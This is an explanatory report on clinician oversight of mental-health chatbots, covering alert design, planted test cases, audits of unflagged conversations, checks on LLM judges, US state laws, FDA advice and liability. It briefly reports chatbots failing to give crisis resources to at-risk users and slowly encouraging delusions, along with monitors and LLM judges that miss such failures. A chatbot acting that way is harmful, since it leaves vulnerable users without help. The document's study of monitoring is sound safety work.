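### What helps, and what it costs

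#### Fewer and better-ranked alerts

The easiest way to reduce alert fatigue is to repair alerts that don't work. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert about suicidal thoughts that relied on old diagnoses in the patient's problem list, such as depression, instead of the reason for the current admission. Nurses also couldn't respond from within the alert. Fixing such a fault removes false alarms without hiding real ones.

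Cutting alerts further can also help. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where reviewers judged 92% of alerts clinically insignificant. A redesign cut the volume by 75%, and clinicians accepted the new system better. The gain can be modest, though. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell only from 93% to 86% after irrelevant alerts were switched off. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, notes that the evidence for ranking alerts by severity, or for software that learns which alerts to suppress, comes from single sites.

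Deleting weak alerts means missing some cases. A drug alert that doctors always override may be worthless, but a suicide alert that is wrong 19 times in 20 may still justify a phone call. A therapy service could instead let serious alerts interrupt a clinician and collect the rest in a list to review the same day. The Walsh trial suggests that clinicians may not respond to prompts that merely wait on a screen, so someone has to be responsible for clearing the list.

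Software that suppresses the alerts a clinician usually dismisses is a worse idea. If the clinician dismisses alerts because they are tired, the software will learn to hide alerts that a rested clinician would have acted on.

#### Judging before seeing the machine's score

A reviewer who writes down a judgement before seeing the software's score has to read the conversation and can't just agree with the score. The company also gets an independent opinion, which it needs to measure how well the software works. A service can still use the score to choose which conversations clinicians read, as long as it includes some that the score didn't select and hides the score until the clinician has answered.

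There is less evidence than one might expect that judging a case before seeing the AI's opinion protects clinicians from bad advice. The dermatology physicians answered first and still abandoned a third of their correct answers when the model disagreed. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Neither result shows how much judging first helps when the advice is bad. The safest version would record the first judgement and send any disagreement with the software to another clinician, so that the reviewer can't change their answer unnoticed.

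Reviewers take longer when they judge a conversation before seeing the software's assessment. Reading the whole conversation may take five minutes, while a reviewer who starts with the software's summary and a highlighted sentence can finish in one. Judging first therefore suits routine quality review better than urgent alerts, where the clinician needs to know at once why the software flagged the conversation.

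#### Planted test cases

The most direct way for a service to measure a clinician's miss rate is to mix invented conversations with known faults into their normal queue and count how many they catch. Airports test baggage screeners in the same way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

Planted cases also make faults less rare. If a clinician reads 200 conversations a week and two are dangerous, adding ten dangerous test cases raises the share of dangerous conversations from 1% to nearly 6%. In later experiments by Wolfe's team, people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of frequent targets with immediate feedback. Nobody seems to have tried this with therapy transcripts.

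Estimating a clinician's miss rate takes a fair number of cases. If a clinician misses 5 of 50, the measured rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 21%. At ten cases a week, even that rough estimate takes five weeks per clinician, so a small service should probably combine the results for its whole team.

The test cases also have to be realistic. If every test conversation contains an explicit suicide threat, the clinician will score well and may still miss a chatbot that slowly encourages a delusion. Clinicians have to write and update the cases, and reviewers spend time on patients who don't exist. The service should tell reviewers that it uses test cases, and reveal each one as soon as the reviewer has responded, before anyone makes a call or pulls a colleague away from a real emergency. It should not punish reviewers for every miss, or they will flag everything to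 be safe and send their colleagues too many false alarms.

#### Limits on review time

Mackworth's results suggest switching tasks every half hour, but the English screening trial found no decline within a normal batch, so a fixed 30-minute limit for reading transcripts would be a guess. With short sessions, clinicians also have to find their place again after each switch, and the service needs more handovers to keep the queue covered.

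A service that plants test cases among the transcripts could find out how long its clinicians can review before they start to miss more. It would compare the share of planted cases they catch in the first half hour of a review session with the share they catch in the second hour. Until it knows this, mixing transcript review with phone calls and appointments is a sensible precaution, and most clinicians would probably prefer it.

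#### Second readers

Two people reading the same conversations will catch more of the dangerous ones than one person would, but usually fewer than if their misses were unrelated, because some conversations are hard for everyone. If each reader misses 20% of dangerous conversations and their misses are unrelated, 4% will get past both. If half of each reader's misses are conversations that no reader would recognise as dangerous, and the rest are unrelated, about 11% will get past both.

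A second reader doubles the reading time, and either reader may read less carefully, expecting the other to catch any mistake. The two should therefore work independently. A service could reserve double reading for high-risk patients and for conversations where the first reader's assessment differs from the software's.

Software can also serve as the second reader. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT that was deliberately wrong in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each piece of advice, based on the opinions of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The rating is cheap and quick, but it may work less well in practice, because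 other models can easily spot an error that a researcher inserted but may share the mistakes a model makes on its own. They may then rate wrong advice green, which gives the clinician another reason not to check it.

Language models are also weak at catching omissions, where human reviewers need the most help. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested language models that check clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. Given a faulty note and a correct version, eight designs picked out the faulty one 79% to 94% of the time when something had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when something was missing. Guessing would give 50%. The better of two redesigned methods, working without a correct version to compare, flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones.

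A company that wants an LLM judge to catch a chatbot's omissions should ask it specific questions, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicide, instead of asking for an overall safety score. This only works for omissions that somebody thought to ask about. A clinician reading without a list of questions may still notice that a patient who used to mention her sister in every conversation hasn't done so for three weeks.

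## Auditing the conversations that nobody flagged

A clinician who handles every alert correctly still won't learn about the dangerous conversations that never triggered one. To find out how many there are, somebody has to read conversations the software treated as safe.

### Why alerts can't reveal misses

Suppose a detector flags 100 of 10,000 conversations, and clinicians confirm that 60 of the 100 are risky. The detector's positive predictive value is therefore 60%, but clinicians can't calculate its sensitivity without knowing how many of the other 9,900 conversations are risky.

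| Risky conversations without an alert | Sensitivity | Expected number in 1,000 random unflagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 60 | 50% | 6 |
| 540 | 10% | 55 |

The alerts are the same in all three rows, but clinicians could tell the rows apart by reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations. If they read 1,000 and find six risky ones, they can estimate that about 59 of the 9,900 are risky, so sensitivity is about 50%. Because six is a small number, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 73%, but clinicians could not work out even that range from the alerts alone.

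### The rule of three

The sample will often contain no failures, but the true failure rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random conversations contain no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, and a higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such samples. So after *n* reviews with no failures, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*.

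| Clean reviews | Probably rules out rates above | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 25 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 2,500 |

If clinicians reviewed 300 of Grow Therapy's roughly 350,000 conversations and found no failures, up to 1% of all the conversations, or 3,500, could still be failures. If they found one failure, that upper limit would rise to about 4.7 divided by the number of reviews, or 1.6% for 300 reviews.

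The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they miss 30% of failures, 300 clean reviews rule out only failure rates above about 1.4%. A service therefore needs to know its reviewers' miss rate, which it can measure with planted test cases. The rule also assumes that the conversations are reasonably independent, because 300 conversations from 20 heavy users provide much less information than one conversation each from 300 people.

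### An audit of 20,000 conversations

The most detailed published audit of this kind is of Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot. Stamatis and colleagues randomly sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research, half from September 2025 and half from December. An LLM judge checked each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but the app's own detector had missed.

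In September, the team sent a conversation to the psychologists if at least one of four runs flagged it. The psychologists had 276 conversations to read, and only 45 contained real signs of risk. They could not sustain that workload, so in December the team required three flags out of four. The psychologists then read 68 conversations, 35 of which contained real signs of risk. A stricter threshold can miss failures, but the September results suggest that this one missed few. None of the 318 conversations with one or two flags was a failure, which the team defined as a risky conversation in which the user received no crisis resources.

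The psychologists would never have seen a conversation that both the detector and the judge had missed. The team therefore drew another 600 conversations at random from the 20,000, and clinicians read them without knowing what the software had concluded. Six contained signs of risk, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in all six. By the rule of three, failures probably occur in fewer than 0.5% of conversations.

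That limit is not very reassuring, because only about 1% of the sampled conversations were risky. A failure rate of 0.5% would therefore mean that half of the people at risk received no crisis resources. The most important question is how often the chatbot fails someone at risk, and only six of the 600 conversations bear on it. The chatbot succeeded in all six, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%. The LLM judge also flagged all six, so its true detection rate could be just as low. To show that the chatbot fails in fewer than 5% of risky conversations, clinicians would need to read about 60 risky ones without finding a failure. With only 1% of conversations being risky, they would have to read about 6,000 random ones, which would take 500 hours.

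### Looking harder where danger seems likelier

Clinicians can find more failures in the same time by reading more of the conversations that look worrying, such as long ones or ones with a low score from an LLM judge. Suppose that, of 10,000 unflagged conversations, 1,000 look worrying and 9,000 look ordinary. Forty of the worrying ones and nine of the ordinary ones are dangerous, and the clinicians have time to read 600 conversations in total.

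| | Worrying conversations read | Ordinary conversations read | Dangerous ones found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 60 | 540 | 3 |
| Sample weighted by risk | 400 | 200 | 16 |

With the weighted sample, the service finds five times as many people who may need a call. To estimate the overall rate, it has to calculate each group's rate and then average those rates, weighted by the groups' real sizes. Dividing 16 by 600 would give 2.7%, more than five times the true rate of 0.49%.

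However, reviewers learn less from the weighted sample about the conversations that look ordinary. If they read 200 of those and find none dangerous, up to 135 of the 9,000 could still be dangerous, compared with up to 50 if they read 540 and find none. A service that wants to help more people should review mostly worrying conversations, but one that wants to show that it misses few dangerous conversations also needs to review many ordinary ones. Grow Therapy, which reviews both kinds, could probably calculate this estimate from its existing records.

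Weighting by risk helps only if the sorting method can identify danger that the detector missed. A language model used for sorting may miss the same cases as the detector. The conversation in which an Ash user wrote about self-harm in a private code could easily have been sorted into the ordinary group, so reviewers should always read some conversations from that group.

Some harm also develops across conversations. Of the three failures the psychologists found in the main Ash audit, two look different when read with the user's other conversations. One user received a crisis line number two conversations later. Another had received crisis resources a week earlier and received them again three days afterwards. Context could also make a harmless-looking conversation worrying, for example if it were the user's fifth that night. A service could pick users at random and read a month of each one's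 conversations. This would take longer but might reveal a growing delusion that no single transcript would show.

### Checking the LLM judge

An LLM judge can score every conversation, but somebody first has to check its ratings against clinicians' ratings, usually by having both rate the same conversations independently. Percentage agreement can be misleading, because if clinicians approve 95% of replies, a judge that approves everything will agree with them 95% of the time. Researchers therefore use statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa, which are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

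*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more careful checks of VERA-MH, a free, automated test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. The researchers simulated 90 conversations between general chatbots and ten invented users. Three clinicians from a rotating group of six rated each conversation on whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, stayed supportive and respected the limits of AI. An LLM judge rated the conversations on the same criteria.

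Agreement (alpha) was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the judge and the clinicians' majority view. A majority view is less erratic than one person's and so easier to agree with, so the higher alpha isn't evidence that the judge did better than a clinician. When the researchers treated the judge as a fourth rater, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as without it, so the judge behaved much like another trained clinician.

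The judge also missed serious problems. Depending on the language model, it caught 77% to 85% of the behaviour that the clinicians thought had high potential for harm. In an audit, those misses would make a chatbot look safer than it is.

All the researchers and clinicians worked for Spring Health, which developed VERA-MH. The clinicians had trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations, so outside clinicians might agree less. Most of the simulated users were at some risk of suicide, unlike most real users, so the study can't show how many false alarms the judge would raise among hundreds of thousands of ordinary conversations.

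*DistressBench*, a set of simulated crisis conversations, uses a panel of three LLM judges. The panel agreed with individual clinicians at an average kappa of 0.73, compared with 0.64 between clinicians. *DistressBench* attributes some of this advantage to the panel's majority vote, which reduces the effect of individual errors. The researchers chose the panel because it ranked first of 455 combinations on the same 75 test cases, so its agreement on new cases may well be lower.

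High agreement can also come mainly from easy questions. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to score 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers against 22 safety criteria. To check the judge, ten clinicians rated 30 conversations before seeing its answers. The judge matched the clinicians' majority 91% of the time, but most of those comparisons were about whether a criterion applied at all. In the 58 that required evaluating the chatbot's reply, alpha was 0.66.

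A judge can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes a judge that was perfectly consistent over three runs but called for a crisis resource in 55 of 65 replies that already contained one. When the researchers asked the same language model only whether a recognised resource was present, it found one in 54 of those 55 replies, so the fault probably lay in how the original instructions phrased the question. A service that tests its judge only by running it twice would miss a fault like this.

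Errors also add up when a judge checks for several things at once. The monitor that Szoke and colleagues tested was at least 91% accurate in each of its eight categories, but it made at least one mistake in 22 of the 100 conversations, and in 16 of those it missed a problem. In seven conversations, it missed a problem in at least one of the four categories about self-harm and harm to others. It caught all 21 cases of users' thoughts of self-harm, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 84%.

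Halfway through that study, the researchers added potential harm to minors to the monitor's instructions and tested it on 50 new conversations. It caught 6 of 11 cases of rude or otherwise inappropriate remarks by the AI therapist, compared with 11 of 14 before. The drop could be chance, or the new conversations may have been harder, but a service should recheck its monitor after even a small change to the wording of its instructions.

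### When the experts disagree

These checks use clinicians' ratings as the right answer, but clinicians often disagree about what a good reply is. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies on eight five-point scales after a 90-minute joint practice session. Differences between the replies accounted for only about 27% of the variation in ratings (9% to 30% on individual scales). The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from inconsistency. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on hallucinations, suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and least about replies on ADHD.

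The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a reply made the chatbot's limits clear. In 96% of the cases where one psychiatrist scored a reply 4 out of 5, another scored it 2. Averaging those scores gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's judgment. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a good score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

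The statistics make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was. The strict psychiatrist gave 92% of replies the same score on that scale, and agreement statistics tend to be low when scores vary so little. Across all the scales, ratings typically differed from the three psychiatrists' average by about half a point. With only three psychiatrists, the study can't show how common each view is in the profession. But Weilnhammer and colleagues also found weak agreement among 27 clinicians who rated chatbot replies for concerning behaviour, with a correlation of only 0.41 between two clinicians rating the same reply.

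VERA-MH's clinicians agreed much more than the three psychiatrists did, with an alpha of 0.77 compared with 0.15. The clinicians had more training, worked for one company and answered specific questions, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. The rubric already defined what counted as a failure, so their agreement shows that trained clinicians can apply VERA-MH's rules consistently, but it doesn't show that the rules are right. Even with these rules, the most common disagreement between two clinicians was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

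An audit's failure rate therefore depends partly on how it defines failure. For example, the Ash user who had received crisis resources a week earlier felt an urge to self-harm, and the chatbot calmed the user but gave no crisis resources that time. The user later wrote that the urge had gone away. The audit counted the conversation as a failure because of the missing resources, but a clinician who cared most about keeping the user engaged might have called it a success. Stamatis and colleagues warn against judging safety only by whether a reply contains a hotline number.

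The Ash psychologists agreed on 332 of 343 conversations, or 97%, which is excellent by the usual standards. But when failures are this rare, even a little disagreement can change the result a great deal. The audit found only three failures, and counting three of the 11 disputed conversations as failures would have doubled that number.

A service could report facts and judgements separately instead of averaging reviewers' conflicting ratings. Clinicians can usually agree on whether the chatbot asked about suicide and whether it gave a phone number. For harder questions, such as whether the reply was too cold, the service could publish how many conversations at least one reviewer considered harmful and how many all of them did. If the two numbers are far apart, the service's clinical leaders need to decide on a policy, because sampling more conversations won't settle the disagreement.

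### Loosening review as a record builds up

Some regulators let clinicians review less as an AI system builds up a good record. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes one such scheme, in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

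By the rule of three, 100 patients without an error would rule out error rates above 3%, and 500 would rule out rates above 0.6%. The table shows how likely a system with a given error rate is to produce an error-free record by luck.

| True error rate | Chance of 100 clean cases | Chance of 500 clean cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | Almost none |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |

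These numbers may be good enough for acne, because the software can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. They would be much too small for checking how a therapy chatbot handles suicide risk. If 1% of conversations are risky, as in the Ash sample, 500 clean conversations would include only about five risky ones. A therapy service should therefore count risky conversations, not patients, before it reduces review.

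The closest scheme in psychiatry also comes from Utah, where Legion Health's AI can renew some existing psychiatric prescriptions but can't diagnose patients or start treatment. The state signed the agreement in mid-March 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce requires a physician to review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the AI's decisions must match the physicians' in more than 98% of them. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the prescription has gone out, with a 99% threshold, and then a random sample each month. The AI must pass patients to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if they ask for a human.

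Setting the agreement rates in advance is a strength, because the company can't decide later that its results were good enough. But the AI could pass the 250-request stage with four disagreements, which would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of nearly 4%, and the next stage with nine, compatible with about 1.6%. All disagreements also count equally toward the threshold, although renewing a drug for someone who is becoming manic is far worse than sending a patient to a clinician unnecessarily. And if physicians see the AI's decision before making their own, automation bias could raise the agreement rate.

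Approving every reply in advance is impractical in therapy, so a chatbot service could start by having clinicians read every conversation soon afterwards, as in the Therabot trial, and move to sampling later. If moving to sampling required 100 patients without a correction, Therabot would probably not have qualified, since staff corrected 13 replies among 106 participants. A more useful rule would allow a few minor corrections but no mishandled crisis.

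A good record also applies only to the version of the tool that was in use and the kind of patients who used it. If a new version failed in 5% of conversations, a weekly random sample of 20 would have a 64% chance of including a failure in the first week. If it failed in 1%, the chance would be only 18%, and it would take 15 weeks of sampling to reach 95%. A service should therefore return to closer review whenever it changes the model or starts admitting people who are more ill, without waiting for the weekly sample to include a failure.

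## What laws and professional rules ask of the supervising clinician

Utah's agreement with Legion Health specifies how many prescriptions a physician must check at each stage, but few laws on AI therapy are that exact. Illinois and Nevada forbid therapists from letting a chatbot treat clients, even under close supervision. Colorado requires the therapist to take part in the conversation. Utah's chatbot law mostly regulates the company behind the chatbot.

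### What the states require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025, lets licensed therapists use AI for paperwork and supporting tasks such as keeping notes, if they retain "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use". AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. But therapists may not let AI interact directly with clients in "therapeutic communication", which includes offering empathy to someone in distress. A therapist who let a chatbot like Jimini's Sage do this would apparently break the law even if they read every message.

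Illinois therapists also may not let AI "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, the ban could cover tools that detect suicidal thoughts, one of the main safeguards in supervised chatbots. The act's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so it is unclear how these rules apply to psychiatrists.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) explicitly covers psychiatrists. It lets clinicians use AI only for administrative tasks, and they must independently check the accuracy of any billing records or session notes it produces. Companies may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Public schools may not use AI to perform a counsellor's mental health duties, which could be a problem for services like Sonar and Alongside.

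In Colorado, a therapist may let AI communicate therapeutically with a client only while the therapist, client and AI are interacting live. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* requires "active participation", which excludes reviewing the exchange afterward. Outside research, reading every reply soon after it was sent, as staff did in the Therabot trial, would not meet this requirement.

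Vermont's rule is harder to interpret. *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026) lets professionals use AI if they review and approve "any mental health services". A clinician must approve every reply if each therapeutic message counts as a service, but one approval might be enough if the service is the whole course of treatment. A state advisory council must recommend any further legislation by 15 January 2027.

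Utah does not require individual clinicians to read anything. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) requires companies to tell users that they are talking to AI and bars companies from selling users' conversations. A company that files a safety policy with the state and follows it also gains a defence against certain professional licensing charges. The policy must explain how licensed therapists take part in development and review, and how the company responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm. The law covers only systems that produce unscripted replies with "limited or no human oversight", so it might not cover a service in which a person approves every message.

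According to Pluribus News' *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails*, New York's law on companion chatbots requires companies to repeatedly remind users that they are not talking to a human, and to refer those who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law doesn't require a clinician. A separate bill on AI in therapy had reached its third reading in the state senate by May 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Regulates the use of artificial intelligence in the provision of therapy* (2025).

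| Law | The clinician's role when a chatbot treats someone | Main products outside the law |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, August 2025 | No level of supervision makes it legal for a therapist | Self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy |
| Nevada, July 2025 | No level of supervision makes it legal | Self-help products that don't claim to offer professional care |
| Colorado, August 2026 | Take part live | Coaching, journaling and similar tools that don't treat disorders and carry a disclaimer |
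| Vermont, June 2026 | Review and approve services | Approved research studies |
| Utah, May 2025 | No individual duty; therapists' involvement helps the company's defence | Scripted tools, and tools that only connect people with a therapist |
| New York, November 2025 | None | Chatbots that don't act as companions |

Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists Maine, Rhode Island and Tennessee alongside Colorado and Vermont as states that have followed Illinois, though Tennessee's law only stops AI systems from presenting themselves as qualified professionals. The clearest duty to review comes from a Texas rule for behaviour analysts, who treat conditions such as autism. According to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), they must personally check all AI-generated treatment material and document the check in the client's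 file. An analyst can feasibly check a treatment plan this way, but checking the hundreds of messages a chatbot writes would be much harder.

The exemptions can reward a company for removing its clinicians. A therapist in Colorado can't let a chatbot treat a client between sessions, even if she reads the full transcript the next morning. But she can recommend a coaching app that nobody monitors, as long as it doesn't treat disorders and states that it is no substitute for clinical care. People with serious problems will use such apps too. Slingshot AI presents Ash as a wellness product, but some users tell it about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

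### What the federal regulator's advisers said

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that its makers intend for diagnosing or treating illness. Its November 2025 slides (FDA, 2025) give an app with daily motivational tips as an example of software outside its rules. The rules do cover computerised therapy for psychiatric disorders, as an addition to "clinician supervised outpatient treatment", but that phrase doesn't specify what the clinician has to see.

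On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its outside advisers about a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who are not in therapy. According to the agency's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the advisers thought a clinician should examine the patient before prescribing the chatbot and agree on a plan in case symptoms got worse. They also wanted the prescriber to have information about how the patient used it. A prescriber could do all of this without reading any of the patient's conversations with the chatbot.

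The committee's advisers were much more worried about versions sold without a prescription. They discussed requiring trials to show that a chatbot working alone performs as well as one with human involvement. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) adds that the advisers wanted evaluation to proceed in steps, starting with clinician oversight.

One adviser, Omer Liran, asked how to stop companies from meeting a human-in-the-loop requirement with too few staff. Chase Chick, who runs Gray Sky AI, replied that regulations should require enough licensed professionals for the number of users, and that licence holders should be accountable when they can't meet their responsibilities. The staffing requirement is sound, but holding licence holders accountable could punish clinicians for understaffing that only their employers can fix.

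The committee only advises the FDA. According to the law firm Steptoe, the FDA had not authorised any AI device for mental health by July 2026. In August, however, the agency admitted Limbic and another company, SonderMind, to a pilot called TEMPO. MedTech Dive reports that participants can collect data from patients without first obtaining the usual authorisation.

Limbic's product Unpacked delivers CBT by telephone through an AI voice. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), an article by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, reports that licensed clinicians review sessions and outcomes, receive safety alerts in real time, and can adjust or take over treatment. The service excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders. Innolitics gives no figure for how many patients each clinician supervises or what share of sessions they review.

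A clinician who joins only after an alert would probably not meet Colorado's requirement for live participation. Colorado exempts some products that the FDA has authorised or chosen not to regulate fully, but none that treat mental health disorders. Unpacked treats depression and anxiety, so the exemption doesn't cover it. Supervision that is good enough for a federal pilot could therefore put a Colorado therapist's licence at risk.

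### Professional guidance and the European rules

The American Psychological Association's 2025 ethical guidance on AI tells psychologists that AI should support their judgement, not replace it, and that they remain responsible for final decisions. This works well when a psychologist receives a draft report and decides what to do with it. But a chatbot's reply at midnight reaches the patient without the psychologist deciding anything, and the guidance doesn't specify how many such replies she must read. At the FDA meeting, the association's Vaile Wright asked for stronger evidence before and after products go on sale, and for a public list of authorised tools.

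The European Union's AI Act is more specific about what human oversight involves. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The act doesn't require anyone to approve every reply a therapy chatbot gives.

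A therapy chatbot would normally count as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must certify. The act, as adopted in 2024, applies these duties to such devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028. Either way, the duties don't yet apply in December 2026.

### Should a clinician have to review every output?

A duty to review every output would make one identifiable clinician answerable for what the patient reads. The patient could complain to the clinician's licensing board, and the clinician would have a strong reason to refuse to work with a bad product. The duty would also limit how fast a company can grow, because it could accept only as many patients as its clinicians can handle. This limit is useful for an untested chatbot, because a dangerous flaw would affect hundreds of people instead of hundreds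 of thousands.

The time a clinician needs depends on the kind of review. Unpacked's sessions last 20 minutes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. A clinician with 30 hours a week could join at most 90 of them live, as many as she could conduct without AI. Reading transcripts is faster, since a session at 150 spoken words a minute produces about 3,000 words, which take 12 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. She could then review 150 sessions a week if she did nothing else. For text chat on Grow Therapy's scale, reading everything would take nearly 100 hours a day.

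Live participation saves no clinician time, so a service that adopts it would need another reason to use AI. Reading conversations afterwards saves some time, but a company under pressure may let it become a formality. Reviewers miss rare errors and tend to accept what software drafts. If the law requires a signature for every conversation and the company pays for only enough time to read a tenth of them, clinicians will probably sign for conversations they haven't read. This could be worse than admitting that nobody read them, because patients and regulators would rely on the signatures.

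Critics also worry about access. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the law could prematurely deny people a safe and effective treatment. There is still little evidence that any generative chatbot is safe without close monitoring, so "safe and effective" is too strong a claim. But many people who lose a supervised chatbot will use a general assistant instead of seeing a therapist. Jacobson warned the FDA's advisers against rigid, prescription-only rules partly because so many people already use general assistants this way.

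Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, told the same meeting that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis, and that patients who avoid therapy are unlikely to heed warnings. Her argument supports more supervision of wellness apps, which most of these state laws leave largely unregulated.

The better rule would require a clinician to approve a diagnosis, a treatment plan or a patient's return to the chat after a crisis. Illinois, Colorado and Vermont already require this for treatment plans in some form. The law could also require the company to employ enough clinicians to answer alerts within a set time and to audit a random sample of conversations. This would be easier to enforce than a duty to read every conversation, because an inspector can check staffing and response times.

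### Liability for a conversation nobody read

Suppose a client tells a chatbot on Friday night that she plans to end her life, and the detector misses it. Her therapist can read the conversation, but he has 40 clients and no paid time to read their chats, so he never opens it. On Sunday, she is badly injured in a suicide attempt.

To win a malpractice case, the client would generally have to prove that the therapist owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable therapist, and caused her injury by doing so. The therapist could respond that no reasonable person in his position could have read every conversation. That defense is weaker if the service told clients that their therapist oversees the chatbot, or if he agreed in writing to monitor it. The transcript was in his portal for two days, and a lawyer can read the crucial message aloud without mentioning the hundred others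 that arrived that week.

The company might then argue that the therapist's failure to act, rather than its detector, caused the harm. Manatt Health describes a state bill that would block this argument, and another that would extend malpractice to excessive reliance on AI. States introduced about 20 bills on AI liability in 2026, but none had passed by midyear. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily told the FDA's advisers that liability usually falls on those who deploy a tool, because technology companies have no malpractice system of their own. Jacobson thought developers should be mainly responsible when a tool directly causes harm.

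A licensing board can also act separately from any lawsuit. Nevada, Colorado and Vermont make prohibited use of AI a ground for professional discipline. Colorado's act protects therapists from liability for defects caused by a developer, but only under its consumer protection section. The licensing board can still discipline a therapist who let a chatbot treat clients, and the protection may not help in a malpractice case.

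### What the clinician would need

A clinician who accepts responsibility for a chatbot needs the power to stop it. Grow Therapy's therapists can already do this for their own clients. A reviewing clinician who finds a fault that affects everyone should be able to suspend the tool across the service without first needing a sales team's agreement. The service also needs somewhere to send clients who lose access, or clinicians will hesitate to suspend the tool.

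The clinician also needs protected time, with the number of hours written into the contract. If each of the therapist's 40 clients has three conversations a week and each conversation takes five minutes to read, reading all 120 takes ten hours. With two paid hours, he can read 24, or one in five. The contract should also cover what happens when alerts use up those two hours. The safest option is for the service to stop admitting new clients until it has more staff.

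Finally, the service needs an accurate record of the review. For each conversation, the software should log who opened it, if anyone, and when, what risk rating they saw, and what they did next. It should mark the other 96 conversations as unread, and never as "reviewed" just because no alert came. This log can be evidence against a clinician who opened a worrying transcript for four seconds, but it can also prove that he spent his two hours on the conversations the service told him to read first, and that the company knew nobody would read the rest.

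Clients should get the same information before they start. A consent form could state that their therapist reads about one conversation in five and that nobody watches the chat at night.

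## What carries over to the oversight of general AI assistants

A person who confides in a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini signs no such form, and no therapist has agreed to read the conversation. People use these programs for everything from recipes to tax returns, but there are so many users that even a tiny share in crisis is a very large number. The companies that make them have therefore built some of the same safeguards as therapy services, including detectors, reviewers and notices to someone who might help.

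### More than a million people a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the first two groups at 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations can change the totals considerably.

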